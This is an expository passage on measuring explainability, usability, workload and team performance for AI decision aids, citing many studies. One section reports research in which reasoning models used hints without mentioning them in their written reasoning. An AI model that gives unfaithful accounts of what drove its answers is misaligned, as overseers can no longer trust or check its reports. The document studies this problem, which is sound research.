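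Everyone then took a test without help. The average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Participants who received useful explanations performed significantly better than those who received empty ones. Compared with no explanation, useful explanations significantly raised participants' accuracy bonuses but did not significantly reduce their average error. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

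Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them. Those who made larger errors gave lower ratings (r = −0.32), but ratings did not differ significantly between useful and empty explanations. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people judged the explanations by how well they had done. Another possibility is that the explanations helped some people more than others, and that those people gave higher ratings and performed better as a result. In either case, such ratings are not a measure of explainability fully independent of performance.

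People can also be impressed by a false explanation. In one of the experiments by Hein and colleagues, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot called Pepper, which guessed their age and named a plant they showed it. Pepper also explained to 34 of them how it had done this. They rated its transparency at 4.69 out of 7, compared with 3.96 among the 39 who heard no explanation, and one of them remarked on how precisely the robot had explained its guess. The explanation was made up, since a hidden person was controlling Pepper and the "guess" was the age the participant had given on a form, plus one year.

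Researchers often control robots secretly in this way. Hein and colleagues only wanted to know whether an explanation would change scores on their scale of perceived transparency. It did, even though the explanation would have failed any test of faithfulness.

The National Academies report suggests that one reason this happens is that an explanation in the language and format of the listener's own field sounds right, which makes it more credible whatever its content. Pilots, for example, may find a system more credible if it talks like a pilot.

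### Testing faithfulness

Researchers have to experiment on the agent to find out whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose that a planner always picks the plan that gets a vehicle to the target soonest, and a separate program then displays some other advantage of that plan as the reason. The operator reads that Plan A's vehicles carry the better sensors, which is true, clear and relevant to the mission, although sensors played no part in the choice. The operator rates the seven satisfaction items 5, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, an average of about 4.6 out of 5.

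The researcher now takes 50 missions on which the screen gave this reason and swaps the sensors between the two plans, leaving everything else alone. The recommendation does not change in any of them. When the researcher swaps the arrival times instead, it changes in all 50. A simple score for faithfulness is

faithfulness = cases in which changing the stated factor changes the action / cases tested

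which here is 0 out of 50. The error would matter on the day a sensor failed on one of Plan A's vehicles. The operator would expect the planner to switch to Plan B, and it would go on recommending Plan A.

When an agent weighs several factors, the score can understate how faithful its explanation is. For example, better sensors might have counted strongly in Plan A's favour without being decisive, so swapping them would not change the recommendation. If the planner rates each plan numerically, researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether the rating changes.

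*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists related tests, including one that randomises a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If the explanation stays the same afterwards, it cannot have described how the trained model worked.

Language models make faithfulness harder to judge, because the same system writes both the answer and the reasons for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint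 also tended to be longer, so a reader might well have found it more detailed and complete.

The models were from early 2025, and the rates for later ones may differ. The models could also use the hints without working anything out in writing. On a problem too hard to solve without written steps, the steps are probably a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

Still, the result matters for any interface that displays a model's reasoning, because the operator cannot conclude that an old weather report had no influence on the plan just because the text does not mention it. Designers should show the inputs next to the reasoning so that the operator can see what else might have mattered. They can also run the swap test on their own system before they label the text as the reason for a recommendation.

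### Opening windows and asking why

Researchers can also infer explainability from operators' behaviour. Software can log how often operators open a window showing the agent's reasons, how often they ask why, and how long they keep an explanation on the screen. These records are easy to collect, do not interrupt the task, and do not depend on operators' memory.

Counts of window openings are hard to interpret. Suppose an operator opens the reasons window for 30 of 40 recommendations. The window may be so helpful that the operator keeps going back to it, or the main display may be so unclear that the operator can't tell what the agent is doing without it. The log would look the same whether the interface had succeeded or failed. Roundtree and colleagues' counts of window openings in their work on robot collectives have the same ambiguity.

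Low counts are no easier to interpret, because an operator who never asks why may have understood everything or given up. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that explanations can discourage questions, for example by overwhelming people with detail or making them self-conscious about how little they know.

Reading time has the same problem, since a long look at a rationale may mean careful study or confusion, and a short one may mean that the operator was busy. The National Academies committee notes that people generally cannot take in extensive explanations when their workload is high. Eye movements are also ambiguous. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* lists them as a measure of both curiosity and satisfaction.

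One remedy is to ask operators why they wanted an explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* includes a short checklist for people who have just requested one, with six possible reasons to tick. An operator who wants to know what the agent just did probably did not get this from the main display, while one who wants to check their understanding of the system may be using the window as its designers intended.

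Researchers can also use the log to compare the situations in which operators open the window. If operators open it mainly when the agent's advice is wrong, they are probably using it to investigate advice that looks doubtful. A stronger test is to disable the window on a random selection of missions. If decisions get worse, operators needed the information in the window, though perhaps the main display should have provided it.

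### The case for measuring satisfaction

Some designers would say that all this undervalues satisfaction, because people ignore explanations they find useless, even if they are faithful. This is fair, and the Pepper experiment gives it some support. Participants also rated what they wanted to know about the robot. They cared most about how far they could trust it (6.45 out of 7) and what personal data it used (6.22), and least about how it worked (5.26). Faithfulness tests alone would have missed these preferences, and designers who relied on them might have filled the screen with accurate details that participants cared less about.

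This is a good reason to measure satisfaction as well as faithfulness, provided that designers test faithfulness first. Satisfaction ratings can then help them choose, from the explanations that passed, the one operators are most likely to read. If designers choose by satisfaction alone, they may pick a false explanation because it reads well, and the operators who read it most carefully will be the most misled.

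## Measuring usability and workload

A faithful explanation is useless to an operator who cannot find it on the screen or has no time to read it. These are usability problems. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international usability standard better known as ISO 9241-11, defines usability as how far particular people can achieve particular goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they achieve the goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources used, such as time and effort, so it includes the operator's workload. Satisfaction is how far people's physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

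The standard treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product, so the same screen can be usable for one group and not for another. John Brooke's *SUS* (2013), a retrospective on the usability questionnaire he invented, gives the example of the original Unix command line. Many people would call its two-letter commands unusable, but they suited the computer scientists who first used them on noisy terminals that ran at ten characters a second. Similarly, a display that works for students in a quiet laboratory might not work for a commander at the end of a long shift.

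### Counting the same success twice

The ISO definition of usability includes effectiveness and efficiency, which partly depend on the same accuracy and speed that count as task performance. A researcher who follows this definition can easily record one improvement under both usability and performance.

Suppose display A scores 70 out of 100 for explainability, and teams using it make the right decision 80% of the time. Display B scores 50, and its teams are right 95% of the time. If the researcher measures usability by effectiveness alone, the same success rate serves as both the usability and performance scores. Averaging the three factors then gives A (70 + 80 + 80)/3 = 76.7 and B (50 + 95 + 95)/3 = 80. Counting the success rate once gives A 75 and B 72.5, so B ranked higher only because its success was counted twice.

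The simplest remedy is to keep accuracy and completion time under performance, and to measure usability by people's opinions and effort. This definition of usability is narrower than the standard's, so researchers who use it should say so. Opinions add information that completion times leave out. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites a study whose participants preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative.

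### The System Usability Scale

The most common questionnaire for such opinions is the System Usability Scale (SUS), the model for Holzinger's causability scale. Brooke developed SUS at the computer company Digital Equipment to evaluate office software, mainly a system for email, word processing and managing tasks. Customers tried the software for about half an hour and were often too frustrated by the end to fill in a long form.

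The scale has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the even ones:

score = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − rating) for even items]

Brooke (1995), in *SUS*, the original description of the scale, works through one person's answers:

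| Statement, in brief | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Easy to use | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 4 | 1 |
| 9. Felt very confident | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |

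The points add up to 22, and 22 × 2.5 = 55.

Brooke multiplied the raw scores by 2.5 because managers found a scale from 0 to 100 easier to grasp than one from 10 to 50. But the new scale also leads people to read scores as percentages and miss that a 55 is rather poor. Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009), in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, report an average of about 70 across 273 studies, fewer than 5% of which averaged below 50. They suggest reading the scores like American school grades, which would make 55 an F. *SUStisfied?*, an article in the magazine of UXPA, a professional association for usability specialists, instead grades scores by their rank among other products. On that curve, scores below 51 get an F, so 55 is slightly above an F.

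Bangor and colleagues also asked people to describe each product with a word or phrase. Those who chose "OK" gave an average score of 50.9, and some project teams took "OK" to mean that the product needed no improvement. These benchmarks come from websites, phones, television menus and similar products, so a score of 70 means that users rate a drone display about as highly as an average consumer product. It doesn't show whether the display is good enough for supervising drones.

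Research largely supports the System Usability Scale as a measure of opinion. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, found no reliability coefficient or validity test in Brooke's original chapter (*System Usability Scale (SUS)*, 2025), but later researchers filled much of this gap. Bangor and colleagues, for example, found an alpha of 0.91 across 2,324 completed questionnaires. The scale is less closely linked to performance. Brooke describes the correlation as modest, and Bangor and colleagues saw some participants fail the tasks but give favourable scores, while others succeeded but gave unfavourable ones.

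The main limitation for transparency is that none of the ten statements covers whether the user understands an agent's reasons. The statement about confidence is perhaps the closest, but the person in Brooke's example gave it the top rating while finding the system complex and cumbersome. An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading the reasons could also feel confident.

Usability researcher Jeff Sauro found that people who had seen a system for only five or six seconds gave it usability scores similar to those they gave after extended use, although scores after about ten minutes were different, for reasons that remain unclear. Five seconds is too short to learn how a planner weighs fuel against sensors, so usability scores may not reflect how well people understand a system. It is therefore not surprising that Bhaskara found that telling operators about an agent's uncertainty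 went with higher usability scores in one experiment and lower scores in another.

### Usability scales for AI systems

Generative AI makes usability scores harder to interpret because the same command can produce a different result each time. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. Interviews suggested that slow model responses had often lowered usability scores, regardless of what people thought of the interface. Some participants also rated the same image differently depending on whether they believed the system had understood what they wanted. Park and colleagues recommend logging delays and false outputs, and asking people after each task what they had expected to happen. Because their evidence consists of reflections on their own work, it is more useful for identifying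 possible problems than for estimating how common they are.

Some researchers keep the SUS and ask about the AI's output separately. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants completed the scale and then rated whether the AI's summary accurately reflected the data. This separates the interface's usability from the summary's quality, although the accuracy rating is still an opinion.

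Other studies use a specialised scale, which may not fit either. *Talk2X* (2025), a study of chatbots for websites, used only five questions from the Bot Usability Scale because the rest did not apply. The researchers also gave all participants a short general questionnaire, which let them compare the chatbot with the ordinary website.

New scales also cover qualities that usability leaves out. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measures whether people feel that an AI understands their values and acts on them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) measures how cooperative an AI seems and whether people feel they are part of a team with it. The six-item predictability scale by Schuff and colleagues comes closest to measuring transparency. It includes the statement "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", but it measures only how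 people perceive the system. In an experiment with 200 people, explanations changed how predictable a text classifier seemed without changing how often people predicted it correctly.

In *Avenir-UX* (2026), simulated users complete the SUS so that researchers can compare their ratings with people's. This could be an easy way to find obvious faults early. But ISO defines satisfaction as a person's response, so a simulated rating can at best predict it.

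### The NASA Task Load Index

Workload is the effort component of efficiency, and researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland based the questionnaire on 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations.

After a task, operators rate six sources of workload by marking a point on a line, which gives a number from 0 to 100. They also see all 15 possible pairs of the six sources and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a source, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is a weighted average:

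workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

An operator who has just chosen between several plans under time pressure might answer like this:

| Subscale | Ends of the line | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Low to high | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Low to high | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | Low to high | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | **Good to poor** | 30 | 2 | 60 |
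| Effort | Low to high | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Low to high | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The products add up to 970, so the workload score is 970/15 = 64.7.

The performance subscale runs from good to poor, so a high number means the operator thinks they did badly. The rating of 30 here means the operator was fairly pleased with their performance. An equally pleased operator who assumed the right-hand end meant success would have marked 70 instead, and that mistake would have raised the workload score to 70. NASA warns in its instructions that the order has confused some people. Researchers should print the labels at both ends of the scale next to any performance rating they publish, since a reader who sees only "performance: 70" may well think the operator did well. The rating is also the operator's opinion, so it cannot replace a measure of what the team achieved.

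Many researchers skip the 15 comparisons, average the six ratings and call the result the raw score. For the operator above, the raw score is 300/6 = 50, nearly 15 points lower than the weighted score. Most of the difference comes from physical demand, which has a weight of one sixth in the raw score and zero in the weighted score.

*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a similar gap with real ratings. Seven people who completed the full version after reading a chart had an average weighted score of 65.29, but the same ratings gave a raw score of 51.81. Ten others who gave only ratings averaged 50. About 13 of the 15 points between the first group's weighted score and the second group's raw score came from the formula, so comparing those two scores would make the task seem much harder for the first group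 than their ratings indicated.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo favour the full version because the weights show where people think their workload comes from. However, its median completion time was 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the ratings alone, and median frustration with the questionnaire was 70 rather than 40. These figures come from very few people. The comparisons also force a choice, so an operator cannot say that mental demand and time pressure mattered equally.

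The dispute remains unresolved in the larger literature. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that researchers could use either. The raw score is probably good enough for comparing two displays on the same task, as long as the researcher uses it throughout and reports all six ratings.

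Low workload can be a bad sign, since an operator who has stopped checking the agent's plans will report little mental demand. A display that gives people reasons to weigh may also demand more thought than one that gives only instructions. Workload can be high even in jobs that look easy. Hart notes that watching a quiet screen for long periods can produce very high workload because it is so boring. Hart also thought researchers were a long way from defining a score above which workload is too high. Ratings also depend on what the person did just before, so operators who try several displays should not all try them in the same order.

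### What interaction logs can show

Nearly every common measure from interface usage logs, such as window openings, has two plausible interpretations, even though logs look more objective than ratings.

| Measure | More is bad if | More is good if |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | The operator has to open several menus to reach one fact | The operator is checking the evidence before accepting a plan |
| Repeated commands | The operator cannot tell whether the first one worked | The operator is testing how the agent responds |
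| Pointer travel | Items that belong together are far apart | The operator is comparing vehicles across the map |
| Time to find an item | The layout hides it | The operator notices a problem elsewhere while looking |
| Display clutter (how crowded the screen is) | Icons cover one another | The screen shows facts the operator would otherwise have to remember |

Park and colleagues saw two kinds of repetition. Some people repeated voice commands to an in-car assistant because it responded slowly and gave no sign that it had received them. In a study of an image generator, people often changed their prompts or sketches after seeing a result, which is a normal way to use such a tool. The two could look alike in a log of only the users' actions. Researchers could usually tell them apart if the log also recorded when the system received each command and how long it took to respond.

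Sometimes the state of the task is enough to explain what a user's commands indicate. In the research on robot collectives, the repeated abandon commands could have no effect, so Bhagat Smith and colleagues could reasonably treat them as a sign of a fault in the display.

Researchers can also remove some of the ambiguity in advance by asking a question with one correct answer. An operator asked for the fuel level of the third vehicle gains little by taking longer, so a slow answer is fair evidence of a poor layout. But this only tests how well people find information they already know they need.

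Totals can also mislead. An operator who makes 20 decisions with 100 clicks uses more clicks than one who makes 10 decisions with 80 clicks in the same time, but needs only 5 clicks per decision rather than 8. And because search time is part of decision time, a researcher who reports search time as usability and decision time as performance is again counting some of the same seconds twice.

### When removing information makes a display easier to use

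In the earlier example of the ship's autopilot that loses its satellite signal, suppose the display originally had a line showing where the position comes from and how far off it might be. The designers remove the line because nobody needs it in normal sailing. With less to read, the crew give the display a higher SUS score, report less workload and find the remaining items faster. But when the signal fails, nothing on the display shows that it has failed.

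Testing the display during failures as well as normal sailing would help, but averaging the results could still hide the problem. Suppose that crews handle 97% of normal trips correctly with the full display and 99% with the simpler one. The signal fails on one trip in a hundred, and crews then respond correctly 90% of the time with the full display but only 20% with the simpler one. Overall success is

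full display: 0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 90% = 96.9%

simpler display: 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 20% = 98.2%

The simpler display still wins, because failures are rare. But if mishandling a failure is 100 times as costly as an ordinary mistake, the average cost per trip, in units of one ordinary mistake, is

full display: 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.13

simpler display: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.80 × 100 = 0.81

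By this measure the simpler display is about six times as costly.

The SUS might not reveal the problem even if the crew fills it in straight after a failure. Brooke says people should complete it before discussing the session, and at that point the crew may not yet know that the signal failed.

Whether the simpler display is more usable depends on the crew's goals. If these include getting the ship safely through a signal failure, the display is ineffective for that goal, and a trial of normal sailing tested only part of the context of use. The designers could object that safety is a separate matter, since ISO lists avoidance of harm as an outcome distinct from usability. They could then call the display highly usable, but they could not use its usability score as evidence of transparency, because the crew can now learn less about what the autopilot is doing.

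The designers' better argument is that people miss things on crowded screens. A crew that has ignored the line for months may not notice when it changes. If crews responded correctly to only 25% of failures with the full display, removing the line would have done little harm. The designers could also show the line only when the signal fails, but this works only if the software detects the failure.

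These questions are about what crews do when something goes wrong, which cannot be learned from opinions of the display. Before he developed the SUS, Brooke studied displays for diagnosing faults in industrial plants, where safety depended on the operators' decisions. He mostly measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, rather than asking for their opinions. The ship's designers could test each version of the display this way in simulated signal failures, and report the results separately from those for normal sailing.

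## Measuring task performance

A task performance score measures the whole team. It seems more objective than measures of explainability or usability, because a ship either stays on course or does not. But a ship may stay on course because a good autopilot compensates for a confused crew, or because a skilled crew compensates for a bad autopilot. Researchers also need to know how well the agent and the operator would each have done alone to find out what the display contributes.

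An experiment described in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows how much these baselines matter. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified pictures of birds. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
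| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel team did better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone, so whether it succeeded depends on the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues call it human augmentation when the team beats the human alone, and synergy when it beats both the human and the AI. They suggest that the bird team scored higher because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A researcher who had only the team scores might instead credit the bird task's interface.

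Experiments on transparency often lack one of the baselines. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that they could not compare aided with unaided performance because their participants had completed only 20 practice missions without advice.

A similar experiment gives a rough idea of how a team's accuracy might compare with that of its members working alone. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two unmanned vehicles, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. In 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. With advice on the plainer of two displays, their acceptance and rejection rates imply that they were right about 82.5%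 of the time. They were clearly more accurate than the program, but no more accurate than they had been without advice. The practice was short and came first, so they might have improved further without help.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

When an operator can only accept or reject an agent's advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
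| Agent is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

If there are only two plans, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one, so the team's accuracy is

accuracy = r × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − r) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

where r is the share of trials in which the agent is right. If r is close to 1, the total can hide poor handling of errors, as it did with the autopilot's rare signal failures, so researchers should report both rates. With more than two plans the formula no longer holds, because an operator can reject a wrong plan and pick another wrong one.

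Participants may correctly accept a recommendation by luck, so Gegoff and colleagues also asked them whether the information behind each recommendation was accurate. When the program made a miscalculation that did not change which plan was best, participants got credit for accepting the plan only if they also said that the information was inaccurate. Some of the studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues instead recorded what operators checked after receiving advice, which gives some idea of whether they assessed the advice at all.

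### Telling suspicion from discernment

An operator who becomes warier will reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from noise, separates this wariness from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, treating inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signals to detect.

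In this application, each proposal causes the operator some doubt, and the operator rejects it if the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong proposals cause more doubt on average, but some right proposals cause more doubt than some wrong ones. The simplest version of the theory assumes that doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right proposals and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

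Let H be the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects (hits) and F the share of right proposals that the operator rejects (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1 because about 84% of the area under the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling wrong advice from right. The value of c is positive when the operator is reluctant to reject advice and negative when the operator rejects it readily.

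Suppose that an agent is right in 100 trials and wrong in 50, and that researchers compare two displays:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right proposals rejected | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
| d′ | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| Correct decisions | 90 + 30 = 120 (80%) | 75 + 40 = 115 (76.7%) |

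With display B, operators catch ten more errors but also reject fifteen more good proposals, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 77%. A researcher who looked only at correct rejections would still prefer display B. Since d′ is about 1.5 with both displays, display B makes operators more willing to reject proposals but no better at telling good ones from bad. Telling them to be careful might have had the same effect.

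Display B could still be the better choice for a dangerous task. If accepting a wrong proposal does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, catching the ten errors outweighs losing the fifteen good proposals. That would be a good reason to want warier operators, but it would not show that display B gives them more information about the agent.

Researchers differ in which response they count as a hit. Tatasciore and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, so a negative c in their paper means a tendency to agree with the program. This choice reverses the sign of c but does not change d′.

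The threshold shifted in their experiment. For about half of the participants, the program labelled each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Highly confident recommendations were right 90% of the time and the others 60%. Participants rejected 64% of wrong recommendations labelled highly confident, compared with 74% of those labelled somewhat confident. They accepted 91% of right recommendations labelled highly confident, compared with 87% of those labelled somewhat confident. The difference in d′ was not significant.

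It made sense for participants to be less critical of the advice when it was better, but they were still too critical. Accepting every highly confident recommendation would have given them 90% accuracy, while their actual rates work out at about 88%. With the less confident advice, they reached about 82%, far above the program's own 60%.

It is hard to estimate d′ when there are few errors to catch. With each display, participants saw only five wrong recommendations labelled highly confident. Anyone who caught all five would have a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so Tatasciore and colleagues used a standard correction that replaces 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. The corrected rate is 0.9 with five trials (z = 1.28) and 0.975 with 20 (z = 1.96). Two operators who caught every error could thus differ by about 0.7 in d′ only because one had more errors to catch.

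### Speed, rare failures and second tasks

Operators can usually decide faster by checking less, but they tend to make more mistakes, which is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose that operators take 12 seconds per decision and are right 80% of the time with one display, but take 10 seconds and are right 70% of the time with another. The second display gives 4.2 correct decisions a minute and the first gives 4.0, but the second also gives 1.8 wrong decisions a minute rather than 1.0. The second display may not be an improvement, since operators might get the same results from the first if they hurried. To find out, researchers can set the same time limits for both displays and compare accuracy at each limit.

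*AI Consilium* (2026) describes the opposite trade-off in a randomised trial, where doctors who used the language model GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Whether that counts as better performance depends on how many patients are waiting.

The way researchers record time also affects the results. Both drone experiments averaged decision times over correct decisions only. If a new display lets operators solve hard missions that they used to get wrong, those slow decisions enter the average, and the display looks slower even if every mission takes as long as before. Tatasciore and colleagues also counted a mission as wrong if the participant had not answered within 25 seconds, so their accuracy scores partly reflect speed.

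Operators may also save time by no longer checking an agent that is usually right. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment took an average of 14.3 seconds to make a correct decision with a program that was 90% reliable and 17.2 seconds with one that was 65% reliable. With the more detailed of two displays, they rejected 76% of the less reliable program's wrong plans but only 65% of the more reliable program's. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants looked less closely at the more reliable program's reasons, but they did not track where people looked.

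Testing how operators handle rare failures takes many trials. If an agent fails once in 100 trials, researchers need about 5,000 trials to observe 50 failures. They can make it fail in a third of the trials, as in the example of displays A and B, but operators then learn to expect failures and will probably catch more of them than they would at work. A better method is to give each operator a long run of good advice followed by one bad recommendation. If 60 of 100 operators catch it with one display and 40 of 100 with another, the difference is unlikely to be chance. This method requires many operators because each can be surprised only once.

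Researchers can also add a second task, such as answering radio calls, to measure how much attention the main task leaves free. If operators choose plans equally well with either of two displays but answer 85% of calls with the first and 65% with the second, the first display probably takes less attention. This comparison works only if scores on the main task stay equal, since operators can answer more calls by neglecting the drones. Researchers should tell all operators which task has priority and report scores for both. A second task also makes the trial more realistic, because an operator with only one task has time to check advice that a busy operator would accept.

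### How teams compare with the better member

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues tested the common expectation that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing each as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Teams did much better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both members when the human was stronger (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

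Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*). The pattern was similar. Teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so for the great majority nobody can tell whether the human contributed anything.

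Two recent medical studies also suggest that physicians do better with AI help than without it, but worse than AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, but the counts in the paper imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time. In *First, do NOHARM*, a randomised study of 101 physicians by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), those with access to GPT-5.4 gave better advice than those using conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians with GPT-5.4 often left out useful recommendations that the model had made. If they had included these,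 their answers would have scored higher than both their original answers and the model's.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) compared the accuracy of clinicians alone, AI alone and the two as a team in seven sets of clinical data. In three sets, the team was more accurate than either member, and the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. For spinal X-rays, for example, the orthopaedists scored 79%, the AI 78% and the team 88%. In the other four sets, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team scored between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

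Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the study of knee scans, the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right in 284 cases, and the radiologists changed to the right answer in only 46 of them. In the 223 cases where the radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, they followed the AI only 21 times. The other three studies show the same tendency less strongly. These clinicians lost accuracy mainly by overruling the AI when it was right, so the problem was disuse more than misuse.

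Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Beyond AI advice*, which used ten datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

Teams can still beat a strong AI if the human knows something it does not or makes different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. In a stock-ordering task in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model did about 10% better than the better of the two baselines. That result comes from only three versions of the task, so it may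 not extend to others.

The evidence suggests that when a human makes the final decision with help from a stronger AI, the pair usually scores lower than the AI alone. AI models have improved since most of these experiments, so people now have less to add on many tasks.

### How a capable agent lifts the team's score

Berger and colleagues give a formula that shows how much of a team's score can come from the agent. Let p be the operator's accuracy alone and q the agent's. When the two disagree, the operator accepts a share s of the agent's right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. For a choice between two options,

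team accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − w) + (1 − p)qs

The first term covers cases where the operator and the agent are both right. The second covers cases where the operator is right and rejects incorrect advice, and the third covers cases where the operator is wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes that the operator and the agent make errors independently and that operators never change an answer the agent agrees with.

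Suppose operators working alone are right 70% of the time. When they disagree with the agent and the display is uninformative, they might as well toss a coin, so s and w are both 0.5. With an informative display, they accept 70% of the agent's right answers in these disagreements and 30% of its wrong ones.

| | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative display | 70.0% | 82.5% |
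| Informative display | 78.4% | 88.9% |

Replacing the weak agent with the strong one adds 12.5 points to the score of a display that gives operators no information. That display then scores higher than the informative display with the weak agent. A reader comparing a 2018 experiment with a 2026 one could easily credit the newer interface with an improvement that came from the newer model.

With the strong agent, operators who accepted all its advice without checking it would score 95%, higher than the score with either display. Berger and colleagues found a real example in a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. People could have done much better there by accepting more advice, without getting any better at telling when it was right.

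The same problem affects comparisons across many studies. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone, but the 2024 analysis found no significant link. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such associations may reflect other features of the experiments. For instance, if the studies with explanations also used better models, their teams would have gained more regardless of what the explanations contained.

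### What performance can establish about an interface

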